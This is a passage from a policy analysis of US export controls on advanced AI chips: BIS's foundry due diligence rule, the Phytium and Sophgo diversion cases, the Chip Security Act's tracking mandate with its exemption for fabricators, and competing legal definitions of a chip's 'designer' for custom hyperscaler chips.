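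Two months after the rule appeared, the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) asked BIS to extend approved status to wholly owned subsidiaries of approved US companies, wherever they are (*Comments of the Semiconductor Industry Association*, 2025). SIA argued that the parent is ultimately responsible for the necessary checks, and that foreign competitors would otherwise take the subsidiaries' business. Most of its argument concerns packaging companies, but the request covers designers too. The change would help Google and Annapurna but not GUC, because TSMC owns only part of GUC and is listed as an OSAT, not a designer.

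SIA also objected to the timing of one of the transistor counts. If a chip's designer has neither status, the foundry needs a statement of the count from the approved OSAT before shipping it the wafers. The OSAT hasn't received the chip by then and can only describe the planned package. SIA thought the OSAT couldn't make an accurate statement without technical details from the foundry. Its other requests included exemptions for chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors and for small batches of prototypes.

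The original rule let designers remain authorized without applying for approval until 13 April 2026. Shortly before that date, BIS moved the deadline to 31 December 2026 to give companies more time to apply and itself more time to process applications. After the deadline, a designer counts as authorized only if it has applied, and only for 180 days after applying. A company that applied on the last day would keep the status until 29 June 2027. Read literally, the rule would treat early applicants worse. A company that applied in May 2026 and was still waiting for an answer would lose its status at the new year, because its 180 days would already have passed.

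If Alchip and GUC are still unlisted, they will lose the ability to attest unless they get approval by mid-2027. Their customers could still attest if BIS accepts the architecture owner as the designer.

BIS made a larger change on 19 November 2026 with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which mainly restricts data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies but also narrows the ways to overcome the presumption. In *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, 이 (2026) reports for South Korea's Electronic Times that transistor counts by foundries and OSATs no longer overcome the presumption if the designer or its ultimate parent is in China, Russia, another country of concern, Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. These designers now need a statement from an approved or authorized designer. 이 explains that BIS wanted to stop Chinese investors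 from setting up front companies in South-East Asia and ordering chips with transistor counts just under the limit.

The change makes SIA's question about subsidiaries more pressing. Suppose an approved US company has a design subsidiary in Singapore, and a foundry treats that subsidiary as the designer of a small chip. Before November, the foundry could count the chip's transistors instead of working out whether the subsidiary was approved. Now it needs to know whether the parent's approval covers the subsidiary. The change doesn't affect designers in Taiwan, so foundries can still use transistor counts for small chips designed by Alchip and GUC.

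The consequences of failing to overcome the presumption have also changed. The AI Diffusion Rule, issued the same week as the due diligence rule, required licences for 3A090.a chips almost everywhere, but BIS announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule. A year later, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) clarified that companies still needed a licence to supply these chips to businesses with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, even if those businesses operated elsewhere. The November rule formally rescinds the worldwide requirement. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule restores the earlier licence requirements for countries of concern and adds the five new countries, with an exclusion for qualifying US-owned recipients.

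TSMC can thus send Amazon's finished chips to the United States without having to overcome this presumption. If it sent them to a Malaysian-owned packaging company, it would need a licence or an exception such as ACM, which BIS kept. So the designer's status has less practical effect on hyperscalers' chips than the long list of conditions suggests, at least while those chips go mainly to US-owned data centres.

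### How the rules reach companies in Taiwan

An advanced chip can go from layout to packaging without leaving Taiwan, but BIS still claims authority over it through the foreign direct product rule. This rule extends the EAR to certain goods made abroad with US technology or software, or in a plant whose major equipment is a product of US technology or software. Chip engineers rely heavily on American design software, and foundries rely on American manufacturing equipment. BIS considers chips above its performance limits extremely hard to make without these tools.

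Under the version for AI chips, officials first check whether the chip has the necessary connection to US technology and meets the performance limits in 3A090. If it does, the EAR apply to it even though it was made abroad. The destination and the recipient then determine whether a company needs a licence. For the first check, the presumption requires a foundry to assume that an advanced logic chip meets the limits until an accepted statement shows otherwise. The duties also apply to transfers within a country, so TSMC may have to do these checks before sending chips to a packaging company elsewhere in Taiwan.

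Whether the foreign direct product rule applies to a chip doesn't depend on the designer's nationality. Hiring a Taiwanese partner such as Alchip wouldn't take Amazon's chip outside the EAR, even if Alchip placed the order itself. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS kept the rule's worldwide scope in November 2026 when it rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule. Congress could use the same approach in a governance mandate such as the Chip Security Act, but it would still have to decide which of the companies within the law's reach must comply.

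### Phytium and Alchip

In the case of Phytium, a processor designer in Tianjin, China, the foundry knew the design partner well, and the problem was the end user of Phytium's processors. In April 2021 the Washington Post reported that a Chinese military research centre was using a supercomputer with these processors to simulate hypersonic missiles. TSMC had made the processors, and Alchip was the design partner between TSMC and Phytium. Phytium provided about 39% of Alchip's revenue in 2020.

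Within days of the report, the US government put Phytium on the Entity List, which names organisations that companies may not supply with certain goods without a licence. Alchip halted shipments, and TSMC reportedly stopped taking new orders. The earlier sales were probably legal. Even the listing may not have covered chips made in Taiwan, because the foreign direct product rule for listed companies then applied mainly to Huawei. In October 2022, BIS extended the rule to other listed companies, including Phytium.

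If the due diligence rule had existed at the time, the result would have depended on which company TSMC treated as the designer. Phytium, as a Chinese company, couldn't have been approved or authorized, but Alchip, which is headquartered in Taiwan, could have been authorized. The vetting form might still have exposed the connection to Phytium, since it asks whether any other party to the transaction is in an arms-embargoed country, but TSMC wouldn't have had to submit the form if Alchip had been an approved designer.

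A truthful datasheet might not have helped either. Phytium's chips were general-purpose processors and could well have been below the AI performance limits. A designer can describe a chip's speed accurately without knowing, or revealing, that a missile programme will use it. A report on the customer behind the partner would have been more useful than a statement about performance.

### Huawei, Sophgo and TSMC

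Since 2020, the foreign direct product rule had barred TSMC from making advanced chips for Huawei without a licence. But in October 2024, the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B AI processor and found a die that TSMC had made. TSMC matched the die to an order from Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer affiliated with Bitmain, a maker of cryptocurrency-mining equipment. TSMC stopped shipments to Sophgo and informed the US government. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei.

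In January 2025, BIS put Sophgo and 15 other organisations on the Entity List in the same week that it issued the due diligence rule. Lennart Heim, then a researcher at the think tank RAND, estimated that TSMC had made nearly three million dies matching Sophgo's order, most of which probably went to Huawei. Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more.

Unlike Phytium, Sophgo presented itself as the designer. The match strongly suggests that the dies were meant for Huawei from the start. If so, TSMC had recorded a real chip business, but not the company that would use the chip. Asking for a more detailed datasheet would not have helped if Sophgo was willing to mislead TSMC about the customer.

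The due diligence rule would have made this order much harder to place. Sophgo's Chinese headquarters would have ruled out both kinds of designer status, so the chip could have qualified only on its transistor count. TSMC's 7-nanometre process fits roughly 90 million transistors into a square millimetre, so a die reaches the 30-billion limit at about 330 square millimetres, and large AI dies are usually bigger than that. A company trying the same scheme today would more likely set up a front company in a country that BIS considers low-risk, or hire an established design partner there. BIS's restrictions on designers in South-East Asia and Brazil address front companies only in the countries it named. The restrictions don't address the use of a design partner, because the foundry would see a reputable firm and might accept it as the designer.

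Custom chips for US hyperscalers carry less of this risk, since everyone involved knows who the customer is. But to distinguish a legitimate turnkey order from a disguised one, a foundry needs the name of the architecture owner as well as the design partner, and the due diligence rule does not clearly require it to obtain the owner's name. Outsiders exposed the connection in both cases, newspaper reporters in one and a laboratory that opened the finished product in the other.

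## What the Chip Security Act would require, and of whom

The foundry due diligence rule makes companies answer questions before a chip ships. The Chip Security Act would add checks afterwards, so that US officials could find out whether an exported AI chip had ended up in China or another prohibited country. The Act is the main US bill on governance features, but it wouldn't directly make a chip's designer responsible for them. Its main requirement applies to exported products, and the Commerce Department, which includes BIS, would decide which companies must meet it.

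### Status in early December 2026

Congress hasn't passed the Act yet but is close to doing so. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that House and Senate leaders agreed to attach it and two other chip export bills to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval they needed on 3 December. He had not previously signalled support for the bills, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

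Negotiators had not released the agreed text when Faisal wrote the next day. The latest detailed wording is in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Representative Bill Huizenga of Michigan offered to the House defence bill in late June. The agreed text may differ from it. Faisal says the Act requires location tracking or inventory monitoring, which suggests that negotiators kept a choice of methods. He doesn't mention designers or fabricators.

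The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an earlier version in March 2026. In July, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported the move to put three export control measures into the defence bill. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a defence bill, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026).

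Congress has passed the NDAA every year for more than half a century, so the Act will probably become law if it stays in the bill, but Congress could still remove it. Last year Nvidia, with White House backing, lobbied to remove another chip export measure, the Gain AI Act, from the NDAA.

### The duty to secure exported chips

Under the June amendment, Commerce has one year from enactment to require a chip security mechanism on every covered product exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism must allow reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted to a country under a US arms embargo or to any other country Commerce names. Covered products include chips under entry 3A090 of the export control list and the computers that contain them, so the main custom AI chips are covered, but general-purpose processors and network switch chips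 are not.

The terms for these shipments come from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), the law that authorises the EAR. An export leaves the United States, a re-export goes from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer changes the user or use of a product within one foreign country. A TPU shipped directly from Taiwan to a data centre in Iowa is none of these, but one shipped from Taiwan to a Google data centre in Singapore is a re-export, even though Google will be the user in both cases.

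The amendment doesn't identify the company that must put the mechanism in place. Commerce must seek public comment on guidance "to clarify the categories of persons subject to this requirement", and it may set requirements that vary by region and by party. For the TPUs in Singapore, the text would let Commerce put the duty on Google as architecture owner, on Broadcom as supplier, or on whichever company arranged the shipment.

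Commerce would have to make this choice quickly. The bill would require it to start assessing possible mechanisms on the day of enactment, report to Congress within 210 days, propose regulations within 270 days and issue a final rule within a year. If the president signed the bill on 31 December 2026, the report would be due on 29 July 2027 and the proposed regulations on 27 September. Companies might not learn whether Commerce expected them to comply until that September date, 95 days before the final rule would be due.

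Commerce would also have a lot of control over how demanding the duty is. The requirement would apply only as far as it is consistent with the recommendations in Commerce's own report, and only to techniques that are feasible and appropriate on the date of enactment. Companies would have few ways to challenge the result, because the amendment carries over an ECRA provision that keeps most export control decisions outside the usual rules for court review. Breaking the rules would violate ECRA.

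### The exemption for fabricators

Under the amendment, the mechanism requirements would not apply to a company that fabricates covered products "unless the person also designs" them. This exemption would most obviously benefit TSMC. It would also cover Intel when it makes a chip to another company's design, but not when it makes its own AI processors.

This clause only removes an exemption. A foundry that designs a chip loses its protection, and Commerce may then regulate it like an exporter or a cloud company. The clause does not place the duty to comply on that foundry or on a designer without a factory. The Act would place that duty on designers only if Commerce wrote its regulations that way. The amendment also does not define "designs", which matters for chips with shared design work.

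The Act doesn't define "fabricates" either. A packaging company turns bare dies into a working product, so it could argue that it fabricates chips. A server maker could argue something similar, because "covered integrated circuit product" includes computers. BIS's existing rules avoid some of this confusion by defining front-end fabricators and OSATs separately, and Commerce could borrow those definitions.

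The exemption creates a problem for unfinished chips. Suppose TSMC sends TPU dies from Taiwan to a packaging company in Malaysia. If the dies count as covered products, this is a re-export and the dies need a mechanism. But a bare die can't respond to a location check, and TSMC, which ships the dies, is exempt. Google or Broadcom would have to arrange something else, such as regular counts of the dies at the packaging plant, or Commerce would have to exclude these shipments from the rule.

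### The power to demand information

Commerce could also keep a record of where each exported product is and who uses it. For that record, the June amendment lets it demand information from anyone involved in a product's design, manufacture, sale, physical security, oversight, distribution, export or licensed transfer. TSMC would have to answer even though it is exempt from the mechanism requirements, and so would a design partner that only drew the layout.

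The table applies both provisions to a TPU that Broadcom supplies under a turnkey contract and Google installs in Singapore.

| Company | Could Commerce make it secure the chip? | Could Commerce demand information from it? |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Yes | Yes |
| Broadcom | Yes | Yes |
| TSMC | No, unless it "also designs" the chip | Yes |
| Packaging and test company | Yes, unless packaging counts as fabricating | Yes |
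| Licensor of circuit blocks | Possibly, but unlikely | Probably, as a company involved in design |

The provisions have different purposes, so they cover different companies. Export law controls goods that cross borders, so the main duty starts with the product and leaves Commerce to find a company that can secure it. Foundries are poorly placed to do this because they normally control neither a chip's functions nor its firmware, and the exemption reflects this. But information about a chip is spread across several companies. TSMC knows who ordered the wafers, Broadcom knows which customer received the chips, and Google knows which building they are in, so an official tracing a missing chip might have to ask all three.

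Commerce could also use this power to find out who writes the keys into a TPU or a Trainium chip and who signs the certificates, which public sources leave unclear, because it may ask for "essential information relating to the chip security mechanisms". The power would be less useful against a customer who lies. In the Sophgo case, TSMC could have reported only the end user that Sophgo had given it.

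### Limits that matter for custom chips

The June amendment lists several things that nothing in it "may be construed to direct" Commerce to do. These limits are weaker than prohibitions because they only stop Commerce from treating the Act as an instruction to do these things. Another item on the list preserves Commerce's enforcement authority under ECRA and other laws. The exemption for fabricators is on the same list, so it wouldn't protect TSMC from the foundry due diligence rule.

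The Act wouldn't direct Commerce to require location verification that "requires physical changes to hardware". If a custom chip can't answer location checks because it has no protected key, the Act therefore wouldn't direct Commerce to demand a redesign. This limit applies only to location verification. Within two years of enactment, Commerce must assess possible enhancements, including ways to prevent tampering, and it then has up to two more years to require any it considers appropriate. A hardware requirement could arrive as late as the end of 2030, by which time the companies will have replaced most of the custom chips now in development.

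Another item covers mechanisms that may hinder what a chip can do, with a kill switch and geofencing (disabling a chip outside an approved area) as examples. This limit would also cover the security module that CNAS proposed in 2024, because the module can stop a chip from running. The limit might even cover a badly written location check that slowed the chip down.

The amendment doesn't direct Commerce to apply any requirements to chips inside the United States, including custom chips in domestic data centres. If Amazon later moved some Trainium servers from Virginia to Ireland, they would become exports and need a mechanism. A hyperscaler that might want to move its chips abroad therefore has a reason to put keys in all of them from the start.

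A company might not need any new technology to comply. The amendment accepts location checks through a landmark server, periodic on-site audits or inventories, periodic attestations by a reliable company, and other methods that Commerce finds convincing. An attestation here is a company's statement that all its chips are accounted for, not a message signed by a chip. A US-headquartered company that makes such a statement must show that it keeps continuous, secure control over the chips, including their repair and disposal. This option suits a hyperscaler that runs its own chips. Commerce would still decide which methods to accept from whom.

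### How the wording changed

Congress's revisions made the Act easier to comply with but expanded the power to demand information. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the original, the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), on 8 May 2025. It contains no exemption for fabricators and no list of limits. The House Rules Committee's *Chip Security Act* (2025), a draft dated 15 July 2025, adds both.

| Provision | Senate bill, May 2025 | House draft, July 2025 | House amendment, June 2026 |
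|---|---|---|---|
| What the mechanism must do | Verify location | Verify location | Verify whether anyone has diverted the product illegally |
| Deadline | 180 days | One year | One year, with a report to Congress first |
| Fabricators | No exemption | Exempt from all the Act's requirements | Exempt only from mechanism requirements |
| Who must supply information for the record | Holders of export licences or other authorisations | The same | Anyone involved, from design to transfer |
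| Limit on hardware | None | No mandate for "hardware-based" location verification | No mandate for location verification that needs physical changes |
| Data-centre test | None | Marketed for AI data centres | Designed or marketed for data centres |

The changes to the exemption and the information power are connected, because in July 2025 the bill exempted fabricators from "any requirements of this Act", which would have included demands for information. The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), a discussion draft that Huizenga prepared that August for the previous year's defence bill, kept the broad exemption and limited the information power to licence holders. The drafters, still unsure how the power would work, left a note in the text: "What is the record that is required to be maintained?" By June 2026 they had narrowed the exemption and extended the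 power to manufacturers.

The wider power matters for custom chips because their owners often don't need a licence. BIS dropped its worldwide licence requirement for AI chips in November 2026, so a US hyperscaler can now send chips to its own data centres in many countries without one. If only licence holders had to supply information, Commerce might be unable to use the Act to ask about those chips.

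The data-centre test in the 2025 House drafts covered only products "marketed" for AI data centres. A lawyer could have argued that this excluded custom chips that a company uses itself and does not market, such as Meta's MTIA chips. The phrase "designed or marketed" covers chips designed for AI data centres even if they are never marketed.

The June 2026 wording on hardware is also narrower than it looks. Commerce could still require a location check on any chip that already has the right circuits. The 2025 drafts might have prevented the Act from requiring one even on those chips, because a check that relies on a key in the chip's fuses could count as "hardware-based".

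Other revisions gave Commerce more discretion. The original bill required licence holders to tell BIS promptly if they had credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or had been tampered with. The June amendment only allows Commerce to include a reporting requirement and does not name who would report. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 applied the main duty "to the maximum extent practicable" (quoted in Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). By June, the standard was consistency with Commerce's report.

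The original bill also required Commerce to study ways to verify a chip's workload and ways to change how illicitly acquired chips function. That work could have led to usage reporting and limits on use. The July 2025 draft deleted both requirements.

### The sponsors' case and the objections

The sponsors argue that tracking would make it possible both to catch smugglers and to sell more chips abroad. In the opening of the Senate bill, they suggest that better detection could allow more flexible export controls and larger, faster shipments to US partners. The June amendment would have Commerce recommend changes to export controls for chips that carry the mechanisms. Senator Elizabeth Warren, arguing for enforcement, said any exported chip "should be tagged so we can tell what country it goes to".

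Faisal reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing on 3 December that smugglers are taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. This is a stronger reason to track Nvidia's chips than to track hyperscalers' custom chips, which rarely pass through resellers.

The Semiconductor Industry Association's main objection is that the tracking mandates may be infeasible. That was a serious problem with the original bill, which gave Commerce 180 days to require location verification on every exported AI chip. The June amendment addresses much of the objection, because Commerce must examine feasibility and cost before it proposes anything, and companies may be able to use audits or attestations. After consulting the State, Defense and Energy departments, Commerce could also waive the requirements if they unduly burden US competitiveness, conflict with national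 security and leave too many foreign chips uncovered. It would have to send Congress a quantitative analysis 30 days before granting a waiver.

The remaining objection is mostly about coordination. Google and Broadcom could each build their part of a location check, but neither can plan properly until it knows which of them must deliver the result. The amendment requires Commerce to consult companies in the supply chain, which should help, but the short gap between the proposed and final rules leaves little time to rewrite supply contracts.

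Representative Bill Foster says Nvidia privately called chip tracking technically doable, Newsroom America reported on 12 November. His account contradicts the industry's public position on whether tracking works. Nvidia's later actions support him. On 30 November it announced that neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States must adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for US government audits. Nvidia probably wouldn't require customers to use the software if it thought the tracking didn't work. This is better evidence than a private conversation, at least for chips with a single designer.

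Rehman, by contrast, objects that the Act is too weak. She points out that the March text calls for "periodic" audits, not random ones, so a smuggler could move chips before the inspectors arrived. She says she has no legal training, but the point is sound, and the June amendment has the same wording. This loophole matters less for a hall full of interconnected TPUs than for a few servers in a rented room. She also considers the deadlines far too long, though they are maximums, so Commerce could act sooner.

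The administration's attitude may matter more than any of these arguments. PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 21 November that "the proper chip restrictions are in place". He was talking about sales to China, and the Act would mainly help enforce existing restrictions, so he may not object to it. But a reluctant Commerce Department could comply with the June wording by accepting audits and attestations from nearly everyone, and it could put the duty on exporters without deciding who designed a chip.

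## What "designer" could mean when the work is split

In the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), a cost estimate for the version that a House committee approved in March, the budget analysts describe the bill's main duty as one on exporters. But the word "designs" would still determine whether a foundry keeps its exemption, and Commerce might regulate designers anyway, because an exporter can't add a protected key to someone else's chip. Neither the latest public text of the Act nor BIS's foundry rule defines the term. It has four plausible meanings:

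- Architecture test: the designer is the company that has the final say over the chip's compute units, memory and software interface.
- RTL test: the designer is the company that owns the RTL code for the chip's compute units.
- Layout test: the designer is the company that completes the physical design and hands the finished file to the foundry.
- Name test: the designer is the company that markets the chip, or its computing power, under its own name. If nobody markets the chip, the designer is the company that uses it in its own data centres.

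### The case for and against each test

Under the architecture test, the designer is the company that decides whether a chip has a root of trust and that usually signs its firmware. If the chip has suitable circuits and keys, that company can add a location check by itself. If the check requires new silicon, the company needs its design partner's help, but as the partner's customer it can require that help in the contract.

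The main problem is that companies can specify a chip in more or less detail. One customer gives GUC a short list of requirements and another gives Alchip finished code, but the test treats both as designers. The evidence is also private. A foundry can't tell from a layout file who approved the specification, and if a partner helped write it, an official would need to see the contract to learn who had the final say.

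RTL is more concrete. Engineers normally keep a dated record of every change, so an investigator could find out who wrote each part. The code also contains the logic of any hardware governance feature, such as the circuit that stops ordinary software from reading a key.

The RTL of a modern chip rarely has a single owner. Licensed blocks typically make up 70–80% of it, so a test that counted lines of code could make Arm or Synopsys the designer of a hyperscaler's chip. Looking only at the compute units avoids that result, but the root of trust is usually elsewhere, perhaps in a block supplied by a partner or an open-source project. A partner's engineers may also write code that the contract assigns to the customer. Ownership is a better basis for a legal duty than authorship, because the owner can have the code changed. But owning the code doesn't by itself enable a company to put keys into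 chips. An RTL owner that could deliver a working feature could usually do so because it was also the architecture owner.

Foundries would find the layout test the easiest to apply, because they know who sent them the file. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) advised foundries to consider comparing the layout files they receive with earlier ones, in case a new customer's design resembles one from a company on the Entity List. This advice points to a weakness in the test, since a front company can send a file that somebody else prepared.

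The layout test works badly for honest orders too, because it tends to pick a company with little control over what the chip does. A layout partner can reserve space on the chip for protected keys and, under a turnkey contract, have the test house write them. But it can't install location-checking firmware unless the chip accepts the partner's signature. If Amazon refused to sign such firmware for the Anita version of Trainium3, Alchip would have a legal duty it couldn't carry out.

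Anyone can apply the name test, because companies publicly put their names on their chips, as Google does with its TPUs and Meta with its MTIA chips. For a custom chip, the test also usually identifies the company that operates it, which can let inspectors in or count its machines without changing any hardware. But a name is poor evidence of who did the design work. If Microsoft used its reported access to OpenAI's chip designs to make a chip under the Maia name, the test would make Microsoft the designer of a chip that OpenAI's engineers had specified. Names can also mislead a foundry about who is behind an order. The test would have pointed to Sophgo when TSMC took the order that led to Huawei.

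### The tests applied to the main chips

The table applies the four tests to six cases, using the public evidence on who did what.

| Chip | Architecture test | RTL test | Layout test | Name test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPU made with Broadcom (Ironwood) | Google; Broadcom possibly a co-developer | Unclear | Broadcom | Google |
| TPU made with MediaTek | Google | Google for the compute die; unclear for the input-output die | Probably MediaTek for its own die; unclear for the compute die | Google |
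| Trainium3, Anita version, made with Alchip | Amazon | Amazon | Alchip | Amazon |
| Trainium3, Mariana version, made with Alchip | Amazon | Amazon | Alchip draws the layout; Amazon owns the masks | Amazon |
| Trainium2, made with Marvell | Probably Amazon | Probably Amazon; Marvell's share unclear | Probably Marvell | Amazon |
| MTIA, made with Broadcom | Meta, though Broadcom shares the work | Shared; ownership unclear | Probably Broadcom | Meta |

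The architecture and name tests point to the same main company in all six cases, while the layout test usually points to the partner. Anita is the only chip for which all four tests give a clear answer, but the layout test gives a different answer from the other three.

The layout test only works when the company that completes the layout also sends it to the foundry. For Mariana, Alchip drew the layout, but Amazon owns the masks. A law based on this test would have to specify whether the designer is the company that draws the layout, which is Alchip, or the company that orders the masks, which is Amazon. Under the second definition, Amazon would be the designer by all four tests.

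For Trainium2, it is unclear where physical design ends. Marvell probably laid out the silicon, but Alchip reportedly helped with the interposer inside the package. If the interposer counts as physical design, there are two designers under the layout test; otherwise, the test leaves out the part of the job that reportedly caused the most trouble.

MTIA is the hardest case for the architecture test because Broadcom co-develops the chips and its chief executive advises Meta on them. Meta almost certainly has the final say because it pays for the chips and runs them, but this is an inference from the companies' commercial roles, not from anything they have published.

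The architecture test is the best of the four for assigning a duty to provide governance features, because in every row it identifies a company that probably signs the chip's firmware or could insist on doing so. The name test gives the same answers here and is much easier to check, so an official could reasonably start with the name and ask for evidence if the company denied designing the chip.

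### What US law says about persons and joint work

Under the Dictionary Act, which sets default meanings for words in Acts of Congress, "person" includes corporations, and words in the singular also apply to several persons, unless the context indicates otherwise. If Congress passes the Chip Security Act with its June wording, two companies could therefore both be persons that design the same chip. The Dictionary Act doesn't directly govern BIS's regulations, so it doesn't settle what BIS meant by "the designer" in the foundry rule.

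Under the June amendment published by the House Rules Committee, Commerce could demand information from any person "involved in the design" of a chip, but a foundry would lose its exemption only if it "designs" the chip. Courts usually presume that Congress means different things when it uses different words in one law. By that reasoning, a company could contribute to a design without being one of its designers. Synopsys, which licenses the circuits for Trainium3's links, would probably be in this position. However, the amendment doesn't specify how large a contribution makes a company a designer.

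Two other US statutes determine who owns rights in a design, but neither gives anyone a duty to make a chip secure. The Semiconductor Chip Protection Act of 1984 protects the patterns of a chip's layers from copying. The first owner is the person who created the patterns, or that person's employer. For a custom chip, that would be the design partner, although its contract may pass the rights to the customer. Patent law lets several people be joint inventors even if they contributed different kinds or amounts of work.

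Commerce's rules for companies that accept CHIPS Act subsidies address joint work between chip companies more directly. The rules bar subsidised companies from joint research with certain foreign organisations on sensitive technology. The law firm Morgan Lewis' *US Department of Commerce Finalizes National Security Guardrails for CHIPS Incentives Program* (2023) explains that Commerce excluded from this restriction engineering work on drawings, designs or specifications for products that one party will buy from another. The exclusion was meant to allow for outsourced manufacturing.

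Broadcom could cite this exclusion to argue that exchanging design files with Google doesn't make it a joint designer of the TPU, since Google buys the finished chips. But the analogy is weak because Commerce wanted to keep ordinary purchases out of a ban, whereas a governance mandate has to cover at least one company that can implement the features. The exclusion also applies however much of the design the supplier does, so it doesn't help distinguish a partner that draws a layout from one that writes half the logic.

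US law starts by treating affiliated companies as separate. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court said that a parent company generally isn't liable for what its subsidiary does. Congress and agencies can depart from this by saying so. Commerce did this for one duty but not another in the subsidy rules it published in the Federal Register (2023). A company can lose its funding if a "member of its affiliated group" breaks the limits on expansion. But SEMI's *US Department of Commerce Issues Final Rule on Implementation of CHIPS Act*, a summary by a semiconductor trade association, says the restrictions on joint research and technology licensing apply only to the funded company itself.

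The June amendment makes a similar distinction. It explicitly lets subsidiaries of US companies attest that their chips are accounted for, but its clause on foundries mentions only "the person". The drafters named subsidiaries where they wanted to include them, so the foundry clause probably doesn't count an affiliate's design work against a foundry. No court has considered the question, and Congress could still change the wording.

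BIS's practice is less consistent. The approved designers in its foundry rule include "Mitsubishi Group", a family of companies, though most of the other entries name a single corporation. BIS also requires applicants to describe their subsidiaries and joint ventures, so it would have much of the information needed to decide which affiliates a listing covers. But the rule does not specify this, and the Semiconductor Industry Association complained about the omission in its *SIA Public Comment on January 16 IFR* (2025).

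### Foundries that also design

Microsoft's Maia 200 is the clearest example of a chip designed partly by a foundry's affiliate. Trade reports say GUC did the layout. TSMC makes the chip and owns part of GUC. Under the architecture and name tests, Microsoft is the designer, so TSMC's stake in GUC is irrelevant. Under the layout test, GUC is the designer, so TSMC's exemption would depend on whether the law treats TSMC and GUC as one person.

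TSMC bought 52% of GUC in January 2003, but by February 2026 its share had fallen to about 34.8%, according to VectorShift, a website that profiles corporate deals. TSMC's annual report for 2024 lists GUC as an equity-method investment, a category that covers companies TSMC can influence as well as those it controls. GUC isn't on TSMC's list of subsidiaries for the end of 2025.

Judging by GUC's board, TSMC probably has more influence over the company than an ordinary shareholder with a third of the shares. Washinmura's *3443 Global Unichip Corp. (GUC) Board Election Results* (2026) reports that since the election in May the board has consisted of TSMC's representatives and independent directors. One of the four TSMC representatives, Lu Li-chung, appears to be the L.C. Lu who is president of TSMC's design technology subsidiary in Canada.

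TSMC would still probably keep its exemption. Under the usual rule, a parent isn't responsible for a company's work merely because it owns all of that company, and TSMC owns only about a third of GUC. A regulator could argue that TSMC's board seats give it control of GUC, but the amendment doesn't mention control. If the argument succeeded, TSMC would lose the exemption only for chips that GUC designed, because the clause refers to "the respective" products. It would keep the exemption for TPUs laid out by Broadcom. Even for Maia 200, Commerce would gain little, since TSMC doesn't write or sign Microsoft's firmware.

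TSMC's design help is harder to classify. In a loose sense, TSMC helps to design nearly everything it makes, since customers build most chips from libraries of logic gates that the foundry supplies. TSMC describes itself as choosing not to design or market products "under its own name", which leaves room for work on its customers' products. It offers customers "comprehensive design ecosystem support", according to a later TSMC annual report, and its wholly owned design technology companies in Japan and Canada provide what it calls engineering support.

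Under that reading, the exemption would cover very little. TSMC made 11,878 different products in 2024, and general design support presumably contributed to most of them. Courts try to avoid interpretations that make a clause useless, so "designs" probably requires work on the logic or layout of the particular chip. Foundries design some chips themselves, such as test chips for checking their manufacturing processes, but those aren't AI data-centre products. But if TSMC's own engineers laid out a customer's AI processor, TSMC would meet the layout test directly, regardless of its stake in GUC.

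Intel and Samsung offer design services as well as fabrication. The word "respective" settles the easy cases. If Intel makes one AI processor that it designed and another that Marvell designed, Intel loses the exemption only for its own design. The hard case is a customer that brings its own architecture and hires Intel or Samsung to do the layout and make the wafers. The foundry "also designs" the chip under the layout test and loses its exemption, but it keeps the exemption under the architecture test.

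The architecture test gives the more sensible result here. Suppose a customer could hire Intel for both layout and manufacturing, or hire Alchip for the layout and TSMC to make the wafers. The work is the same and the customer controls the chip's functions either way, but under the layout test only Intel would lose the exemption. Intel could regain it by moving its design services into a separate subsidiary, without changing any engineer's job. That is a good reason to doubt any test that depends heavily on company structure.

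The approved lists don't help with this case. Unlike Intel, Samsung is listed only as a packaging company, but it designs its own phone processors, so its absence from the designer list doesn't mean it designs no chips. BIS's explanation of the foundry rule described front-end fabricators as manufacturers of chips "designed by another party", but the formal definition omits those words and covers any company that provides fabrication services. If Commerce borrowed the formal definition for the Chip Security Act, Intel would count as a fabricator of Marvell's chips, and the distinction between those chips and Intel's own would still depend on the word "respective".

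### Packages with another company's chiplet

One planned version of Amazon's Trainium4 would put a small Nvidia die, or chiplet, in the same package as Amazon's compute dies. If "designer" applies to each die separately, Nvidia would be the designer of one and Amazon of the others. If it applies to the finished package, one company might have to answer for all of it.

Export rules mostly apply to the package as a whole. Performance density, for example, depends on the combined area of all the advanced logic dies. Suppose a chip has a total processing performance of 4,000 and a compute die of 600 square millimetres. Its density is 4,000 / 600, or 6.67, above the 5.92 limit, so it falls under 3A090.a. If another company adds an input-output die of 100 square millimetres, made on a sufficiently advanced process, the density drops to 5.71 and the package moves to a less strictly controlled category.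 Neither company can classify the product from its own die alone. Today's main custom chips have a total processing performance far above 4,800, where density no longer affects the classification, but smaller ones could be close to the density limit.

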